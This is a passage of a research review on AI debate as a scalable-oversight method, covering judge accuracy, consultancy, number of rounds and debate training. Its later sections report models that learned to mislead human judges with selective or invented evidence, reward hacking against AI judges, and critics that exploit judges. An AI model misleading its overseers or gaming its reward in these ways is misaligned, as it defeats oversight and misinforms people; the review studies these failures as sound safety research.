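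The counter-arguments were fairly good. Parrish and colleagues graded those written for four texts and found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the opposing argument. On a ten-point scale, counter-arguments for right answers averaged 7.9 and those for wrong answers 7.1, a gap of 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the opening arguments. The wider gap fits the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The graders could see this difference after reading the whole text, but it did not make the judges more accurate.

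Some questions may also have been poorly suited to rebuttal. The graders noticed that when one answer was plainly false, its defender had to lie or quote out of context, and was at a clear disadvantage. When the question was about something like the mood of a story, both answers could be partly right, so there was less for a reply to expose.

A more serious limitation is that the opening arguments came from the earlier experiment, whose writers knew that nobody would answer them. The two-turn experiment therefore tests whether a reply can undo a misleading argument, but not whether writers would mislead less if they expected a reply.

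### Up to six rounds between AI models

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and several AI models as judges that could not see the story. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. After the second round, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, got significantly worse, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. But consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because the judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant after asking more questions.

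Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, because the honest debater keeps failing to find the best quotations. However, when GPT-4-Turbo rated draft arguments for persuasiveness in their experiments, it gave the dishonest debater's drafts lower ratings in later rounds and the honest debater's drafts higher ones. So the later arguments may have favoured the honest debater without making the final verdict more accurate.

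They still used three rounds in their main experiments, to give debaters time to criticise their opponent and answer criticism. They did not vary the number of rounds for human judges. In a survey during the trial experiments, none of the 16 human judges who replied said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Human judges may therefore benefit more from replies than AI judges do, though those who think another round would be useful might not judge more accurately with one.

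Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three turns to one and found no significant change in accuracy. Their tasks included questions about hidden texts, mathematics, logic and images, so the result isn't limited to science fiction stories. They also found no significant difference between debates in which both sides wrote at the same time and debates in which one side saw the other's latest argument first.

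That second comparison is the closest to the television example, where the best use of a reply cuts wrong verdicts from five in 32 to three in 32. Even with perfect debaters and a perfect judge, this is a gain of only about six percentage points. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, so they could easily have missed an effect this small on any one task. Their results are therefore better evidence against a large benefit than a small one.

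### Why have replies helped so little?

The explanation with the most support is that judges don't make good use of rebuttals. In the two-turn experiment, most counter-arguments engaged with the other side and the honest ones were better than the dishonest ones, yet accuracy stayed the same. Of the AI judges, only the weaker one got worse as the debate went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to AI models because companies mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. They suggest training judges for the task.

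AI debaters are also partly to blame. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the honest debater had not responded adequately to the opponent. Debaters also often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. Another round can't help much if the honest side just repeats itself. But this doesn't explain the two-turn experiment, where the writers did engage.

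It's also possible that opening arguments already answer much of what the opponent will say, as in the alien ship debate. A reply would then matter only when the opponent says something unexpected. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate's whole gain over consultancy came from the critic's opening message, though their tasks had no hidden document.

The prospect of a reply might also keep debaters honest from the start. If so, the first round would already have the benefit, and comparing one round with three would miss it. Khan and colleagues explained the game to their debaters before each round, so this could have happened in their experiment. It seems doubtful, though, because the models had not been trained in debates where an opponent punished their lies. People who care about their place on a leaderboard have more reason to be careful, but Michael and colleagues never compared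 their debates with debates without replies.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these effects. Experimenters would tell half the writers that an opponent will answer them and the other half that nobody will, then show judges only the opening arguments. If judges did better with the first group's arguments, the threat of a reply would help even when nobody replies.

Kenton and colleagues expect that, with training, AI debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent has just said. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from mathematics problems, where nothing is hidden from the judge. There, an extra round of debate could compensate for a weaker judge during training. For hidden documents, however, the training that Khan and colleagues cite (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used only single-turn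 debates.

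## Does debate help when the judge can see everything but understands less?

Debate sometimes helps in this case, but less reliably than when the document is hidden from the judge. Judges who can see everything still usually do better after hearing two opposing advisers than after hearing a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. But they often do no better than they would with no advisers.

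When the judge can't see a document, a debater can supply the missing fact by quoting it, for example by showing the passage in which an instructor switches off the simulator. Quotation doesn't help in the same way when the judge lacks ability. Suppose the debaters disagree about a long proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, and the judge has the whole proof but can't follow it. Quoting a line from it tells the judge nothing new. An opponent can still win by pointing out that when *n* is 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, because the judge can check that with a calculator. But if the mistake is that line 12 applies a theorem to a case it doesn't cover, the judge has to understand the theorem to see who is right. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues call information asymmetry a poor proxy for a capability gap. Even when the judge has all the information, a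 debater can get away with a lie if exposing it takes more reasoning than the judge can manage.

The right comparison is also different, because a judge who can see the whole problem may be able to solve it alone. Debate is worth using only if the judge does better with it than without it.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison of the two situations, using nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One set of graduate-level science questions appeared in both forms. In one version only the debaters had an article explaining the answer, and in the other nobody did.

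The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four judges. But debate was not a very good substitute for reading, and every judge did best when it read the text itself.

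With nothing hidden, the results on the written questions depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. That leaves one judge with a small gain and one with no clear gain. A single result at p = 0.037 among several comparisons could easily be luck.

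Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge who works through the problem may disregard the debaters' better reasoning. If so, a judge who understands less must choose between trusting arguments it can't assess and trusting its own poorer reasoning.

Consultancy is a weak comparison, but Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the written questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed with it would score 84% without catching any of its mistakes.

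When a second debater had to defend the other answer, judges caught many more of the first debater's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. On these questions, overall accuracy was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones. Adding an opponent therefore wouldn't help someone who only wants correct answers, but it could help someone trying to find out when a strong model is wrong.

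### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed forced lying from both debate and the condition they compared it with. In their debates, a proposer argues for its own solution to a problem, a critic (a second copy of the same model) says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge rules on the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only the proposer.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Software can check both kinds of solution, so the experimenters knew which verdicts were right.

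They measured the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that the judge approves. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "incorrect". If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

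| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

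In the three successful pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. A proposer's explanation makes judges more likely to agree whether or not the solution works. The critic gives them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

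Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objections rather than summarize them as testimony.

To test the second condition, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had checked the solution for itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge did so in 78–100% of cases. In the other two pairs, judges often stopped checking once a critic had spoken. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

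The first condition is easier to believe than the second. In both failed pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a judge who checked every objection would have had little to gain. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge who doesn't check its objections. The experiment also had only five pairs, and the successful ones were the most capable. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis.

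The most relevant result for single-turn debate is that the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

However, a single critique differs from two independent arguments. The critic has read the solution and replies to it, whereas each writer in the document experiments had to guess what the opponent would argue. The critic is also free to agree, which makes its disagreement informative. A debater assigned to defend the other answer always objects, even when the first answer is obviously right.

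That second difference also limits what we can learn from the experiment about untrustworthy advisers. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. They had learned roughly what the critic knew, but this critic was not assigned to mislead them.

### 507 people and ten technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges as well as AI ones in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has accepted. Their questions cover ten technologies, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and each question offers two statements. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the second is that the government paid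 for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Participants' prior beliefs could easily have distorted the result, because if most had already known the answers, debate could have corrected few of them and misled many. So before showing anyone a debate, Carro and colleagues asked each participant a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They aimed for a sample in which half held the true belief and half the false one, and when the split was uneven, they randomly dropped some responses from the larger group. They also wrote the false statements to fit the false general beliefs. This let them measure how often debate corrects people and how often it misleads them.

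The main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants across five experiments, who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

A final accuracy of 57.6% is modest, since guessing would give 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this score alone isn't enough to conclude that they did better than chance. The evidence that they improved is stronger, but their accuracy started below chance because the sample deliberately included so many people with false beliefs. Those people made up half the sample, and their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is a large gain but still worse than guessing. The other half's accuracy rose from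 62% to 70%.

The 16-point gain may also be too high. In two of the other experiments, people read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it in a group. When their verdicts are included, accuracy across about 320 people rose from roughly 48% to 59%.

These questions also aren't a hard test of understanding. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they are difficult because people lack specialist knowledge, not because they require long chains of reasoning. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cites Concorde, a passenger jet that entered service in 1976. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who can't settle this is missing a fact about Concorde. So the judge's disadvantage is partly a lack of information, even though neither debater had a private document. Also, no specialist checked the statements.

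### Why did the AI judges gain less?

The AI judges in the same study had mixed results. Most could already answer many of the questions correctly, presumably because of their training data. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, had a larger drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

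Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, to make them more like the human participants. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate did no better than consultancy, with or without the instructions. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise their answer if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model might therefore keep its answer because it was playing a role rather than because the argument was unconvincing.

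One explanation is that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results, in which the weakest judge and the judge identical to the debaters both did worse with debate. It fits the human judges less well. They gained more than most of the model judges did, even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap between judge and debaters was widest for humans.

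Another explanation, also from Carro and colleagues, is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The people didn't know the facts, while the larger models mostly did. This explains more of the pattern, but not the result for Gemma-3-4B, which lacked many of the facts and still got worse. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't vary the knowledge gap while keeping everything else the same.

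### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as a topic people have strong feelings about. They recruited as judges 34 people who accepted mainstream scientific views about it and 34 who were skeptical. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks do. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds.

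Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges ended at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Skeptical judges ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not significant. A direct test found no significant difference in debate's benefit between the two groups (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

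The published percentages from both human experiments make it possible to work out how often judges changed their minds in each direction:

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
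| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |

Debate corrected people no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that it misled fewer of those who were already right. (Among Rahman and colleagues' skeptical judges, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two procedures.)

This makes sense, because nobody contradicts a consultant who defends a falsehood. When a consultant with the wrong answer challenged a judge who had the right one, the judge gave in about half the time. An opponent gives such a judge a reason to hold firm. But a judge needs less protection from an adviser who lies less often, so these experiments probably overstate how much an opponent would help a judge whose adviser is mostly honest.

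Debate also reduced judges' overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that baseline after debate and worse than it after consultancy.

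AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy in all four versions that Rahman and colleagues tried, unlike Claude Sonnet 4 in the later study. The default GPT-4o judge scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as the human judges. It scored 78.5% when it played a person whose background and beliefs the debaters knew. Debate may have worked better here because the experimenters gave the debaters reference sources to cite. The debates could therefore supply evidence that even a judge identical to the debaters might not have remembered, much as quotations do for a judge who can't see the document.

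### Should the advisers oppose each other at all?

Jiang and colleagues think it is a mistake to make a weak judge choose between two experts. In July 2026 they proposed that the experts work together instead. Each expert reads the other's argument, tries to find the exact point where they disagree, and may then change its answer. The judge sees the whole exchange.

The experiment used 620 expert-level questions, most of them too hard for the judges. On each question, two strong models had given different answers, one of which was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

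| Help for the judge | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate, with replies | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

Picking between the two experts' answers at random would score 50%, so debate gave these judges no useful way of choosing between them. They did eight percentage points better when the experts argued independently, the condition closest to single-turn debate. The experts' replies to each other may have made the arguments harder to follow without making the truth clearer, though this pattern did not hold for all pairs of experts and sets of questions.

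The result for collaboration is less impressive than it looks. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so it added almost nothing to the experts' agreement. On average, the better expert in each pair was initially right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who always followed that expert would have done slightly better than one who watched the collaboration. With stronger judges, debate beat collaboration by about three points. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are generally honest, whereas debate is meant to work when one of them isn't.

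### Which hidden-document findings have carried over?

The advantage of debate over consultancy has carried over best. It appears across Kenton and colleagues' tasks and in both human experiments. In three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, it appears even when the lone adviser doesn't have to lie. The finding that extra rounds add little has also carried over, at least for AI judges.

Human judges' confidence after a debate still helps predict whether they are right when nothing is hidden. Carro and colleagues found that judges were right in 61% of all verdicts and in 74% of those where they were at least 75% confident. As in the hidden-document experiments, someone could use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look.

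The benefit of stronger debaters has carried over only weakly to questions where the judge can see everything. Kenton and colleagues compared four models as debaters and found that the more persuasive ones made judges more accurate when the text was hidden. On the written questions with nothing hidden, neither the debaters' persuasiveness nor the judges' accuracy varied much. They suggest that a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what the debaters tell it.

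Debate's large advantage over a judge who answers alone has not carried over to tasks with no hidden document. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and the AI judge. When nothing was hidden, people gained 7 points on claims about COVID-19 and 16 on new technologies. For AI judges without assigned beliefs, the change in accuracy on the technology questions ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25.

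## Does training debaters to win make judges more accurate?

Debate training made the judge about four percentage points more accurate in the main experiment with hidden stories. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates, and the judge became more accurate as the model became harder to beat. Training the same model to persuade a judge without an opponent had no clear effect on accuracy. In later experiments with mathematics problems, debate training improved the models' answers, but it also taught the critics to mislead the judge.

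### How a verdict becomes a reward

Irving and colleagues proposed training models to debate. This training requires a reward, a number that measures how good each output was, which comes from the judge's verdict.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a version with single-turn debates over hidden QuALITY stories. The debaters are two copies of Claude 2, which was Anthropic's main model at the time, and the judge is also an AI model. If the judge gives answer A a probability of *p*, the debater arguing for A receives a reward of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the other debater receives the negative of that number. For example, if the judge gives A 80%, the rewards are +1.39 and −1.39. Training then makes the model more likely to produce arguments like the winning one and less likely to produce arguments like the losing one.

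In self-play, the model argues against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. It has to argue for both answers to every question, so it can't do well by picking the easier side. Experimenters can calculate the reward without knowing the right answer, so the method could in principle work on questions that no supervisor can answer. Self-play should make judges more accurate if better arguments help the right answer more than the wrong one.

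### Rating one answer without an opponent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more usual method, a second model learns to predict people's ratings and the chatbot learns to write answers that this model rates highly, but nobody argues for the other side.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried this on QuALITY with a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. In one version of the experiment, the reward came from a model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about these stories, and in the other, from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers. After training, 35 people judged the answers with access to the full story and three minutes per question.

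After training, judges approved of the model's answers more often, by 6.0 points with the first reward and 9.4 with the second, but the answers were barely more accurate. The judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the first reward, which is worse than chance between two options, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the second. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments.

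This training is close to the open consultancy that Roger recommended, because the model chose which answer to defend. Roger had hoped such a model would learn to choose the true answer. This one didn't, but a model this small may often not have known which answer was true. Wen and colleagues didn't train any debaters, so their result shows the problem that debate is supposed to solve, but not whether debate solves it.

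### A first attempt with one turn

Radhakrishnan chose the single-turn format because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lacked the coherence to debate over several rounds. They might still be able to write a good opening statement that answered the most obvious objections in advance.

Training on 1,586 questions made the debaters more persuasive, but for any given judge, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge, using the correct answers. Both figures average over debaters from every stage of training, so the rise reflects a better judge and not better debaters. A judge that saw only the question and the options stayed at about 67% despite the same training, which suggests that the main judge had learned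 something about evaluating arguments.

### Training a small model to win

Arnesen and colleagues found that link a year later. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and each side made two speeches about a hidden story.

They began by improving the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version was overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time even though the consultant was right only half the time. A consultant training against such a judge would have had little to learn, and debate would have looked good by comparison. So Arnesen and colleagues first trained the judge on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They then trained the debater in four steps:

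1. The model learned to imitate debate speeches from the same two experiments.
2. It debated a copy of itself. One side wrote two versions of each of its speeches, and the debate continued separately from each version.
3. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence in that side's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the version.
4. The model learned to favour the version with the higher score.

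The last step accounted for how far apart the scores were. If two versions scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model learned to prefer the first with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))). For scores of 70% and 50%, this probability is 80%. For scores of 55% and 50%, it is only 59%, so a narrow win counts for much less than a clear one.

The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate speeches. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the imitation-only version did (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues had not trained the judge on these debaters or rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. But four percentage points on 433 test questions is about 17 questions, too few to produce such a small p-value from one verdict per question. The significance test must therefore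 count repeated verdicts on the same questions, so the p-value overstates how certain the result is for new questions.

Consultants also learned to win. The judge believed the initial consultant 36% of the time and the fully trained one about half the time. The judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested the consultants in three formats, to find out where debate's advantage comes from. These are the average accuracies over all stages of training:

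| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Double consultancy, in which neither side reads the other's speech, accounts for seven of those points. The remaining two come mostly from harder questions, which the model could not answer before self-play. Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on those questions (65.7% against 62.0%), compared with only 0.3 points on questions the model could already answer (82.5% against 82.2%).

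Training also changed how the models argued. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied a lot, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. When Arnesen and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o without special training, the debaters that had done best with the original judge again did best (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant seems to have learned partly what worked on the original judge, while the debater seems to have learned something more general.

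### Two kinds of training, one format

In an appendix, Arnesen and colleagues report the most informative result for single-turn debate. They trained two more models to give only one speech, one model through debate and the other through consultancy. They tested both the same way, by showing the judge two independent speeches for opposite answers. A single-turn debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from what the models learned in training.

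At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both models. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debate-trained model than with any saved version of the consultancy-trained one. These differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultancy version. Judges were as accurate after single-turn debates as after two-turn debates.

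One explanation is that an opponent changes which arguments training rewards. Suppose a model can either quote a relevant passage or declare that the story settles the matter. A judge who hears nothing else might be 65% convinced either way, so consultancy training gives the model no reason to quote. If an opponent has quoted something, the judge might be 35% convinced by the declaration and 50% by the quotation, so training will favour the quotation. This fits the way the two-turn models changed, with debaters quoting more and consultants quoting less.

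Some rhetorical tricks still work against an opponent, however. If emphatic language sways the judge regardless of what the other side writes, an emphatic speech will beat a plain one, and both copies will learn to be emphatic.

A less interesting explanation is that only the debate-trained model had practised persuading a judge who reads two speeches. The consultancy-trained model had practised with a judge who reads one. If so, debate training would still be the better choice for anyone who plans to show a judge both sides. But the result would mainly show the benefit of training a model for the way it will be used, and would be weaker evidence about whether competition encourages informative arguments.

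The evidence is suggestive but limited. The experimenters did only one training run of each kind, and saved versions from the same run are similar, so a single lucky run could put all of them ahead. They also tuned the settings separately for debate and consultancy, so the presence of an opponent may not have been the only difference. The difference at the end was not significant, which leaves open whether the consultancy-trained model was catching up. Several runs of each kind would resolve most of these doubts and should be affordable with a model this small.

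### From better arguments to better answers

When experimenters assign the answers, training can improve a model's arguments but not its choice of answer. Two studies from 2026 let the model choose its answer. They use the same roles as Elasky and colleagues, a proposer, a critic and a weaker AI judge, but on mathematics problems. The critic earns its reward when the judge rejects the solution. Both studies aim to train a model that solves problems well, and judge accuracy matters mainly as a means to that. After training, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks force the proposer to give correct solutions.

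Both studies include two comparisons. In one, the model learns from the judge's verdicts without a critic. In the other, it learns from the correct answers, which wouldn't be available for the tasks debate is meant for.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, debate training led to more correct solutions than training without a critic, but fewer than training on the correct answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already distinguish correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly.

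The weaker judge's verdicts got much worse during the longer of the two kinds of debate. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The solutions kept improving anyway, probably because the training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones is very inaccurate, but correct solutions still earn more reward on average. So training can improve a model's answers while making the judge less accurate.

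Wells and colleagues call these results "signs of life" and make no claim about which method is better. They published curves from a single random seed, and they put more effort into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic.

### Scoring well without solving the problem

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues looked at reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. They used math problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The debaters were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were for "correct", the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

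Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising, but its solutions eventually got worse. It had learned to write things that made the judge accept wrong answers, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| What the model learned from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
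|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy didn't fall after peaking. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then. The averages cover three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

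The result also depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the judge's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit does this, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

Even the restrained critics were not very honest. Their standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, the reward overrode that instruction too, and training brought its accuracy back to about the usual level.

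The two studies differ on how much the critic reduces the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues used problems that were too easy, since the debaters could already solve and assess most of them. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their own debates, in which the critic always spoke last and had no reason to be honest. But Kenton and colleagues' main debates had the same features, so the word limit and the harder problems are more likely to explain the difference.

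### Does the critic have to learn?

A debate could help just by giving the judge a second opinion, in which case the critic wouldn't need training. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that critics who didn't learn were no better than having no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, selected the most persuasive of up to 20 drafts as a substitute for training. On their ten programming problems, however, adding a critic kept the proposer from fooling the judge even when the critic's drafts weren't selected this way. Selecting them as well gave no significant further gain, though ten problems are far too few to settle the matter.

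In another preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two independent solutions to the same problem and rewarded whichever one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This result is less encouraging for single-turn debate, because the setup is the closest in their study to two arguments without a reply. In the single-turn experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, however, training against an independent argument helped.

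The hidden stories may explain the difference. In the story experiment, a debater could gain by finding good verified quotes, which the mathematics judge did not have. The debaters also had to defend opposite answers, whereas two independent mathematics solutions can reach the same answer, leaving the judge to choose between them on style. Nobody has tested these explanations.

### Can an AI judge give the reward?

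All of these experiments used AI judges, because training needs too many verdicts for people to give. A run of 100 steps in the study by Wells and colleagues involved 51,200 debates and cost about $250. When the judge is wrong, the model is trained on the wrong verdict. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI models, and they take this as a reason to doubt fully automated training where the stakes are high.

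*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) supports the concern mathematically. In its formal model, small errors in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce what a model learns, and having the debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate. Such errors don't always stop learning, since the solutions in the Wells study improved despite a very poor judge. But that judge still preferred correct solutions on average. If it had come to prefer wrong ones, the same training would have made the solutions worse.

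### What one turn can teach

A single turn makes training simpler because each debate needs only two arguments and one verdict, and the verdict comes directly after the arguments being rewarded. With two turns, Arnesen and colleagues had to estimate the value of an opening speech from several possible continuations, and a debater could lose after a good opening because of a bad reply.

Single-turn debate also removes the advantage of speaking last, because the debaters write independently and neither can adapt to the other. Kenton and colleagues think their critic could exploit the judge partly because it saw the proposer's solution and could adapt its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any attack.

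But single-turn training never rewards the model for answering what its opponent actually wrote. The model can learn to quote more and to anticipate common objections, as Radhakrishnan hoped, but it can't learn to notice that a particular quotation is misleading and find the passage that corrects it. So far this has mattered little, since judges have been just as accurate after one turn as after two, and Elasky and colleagues found (without any training) that the first critique provided all of debate's benefit.

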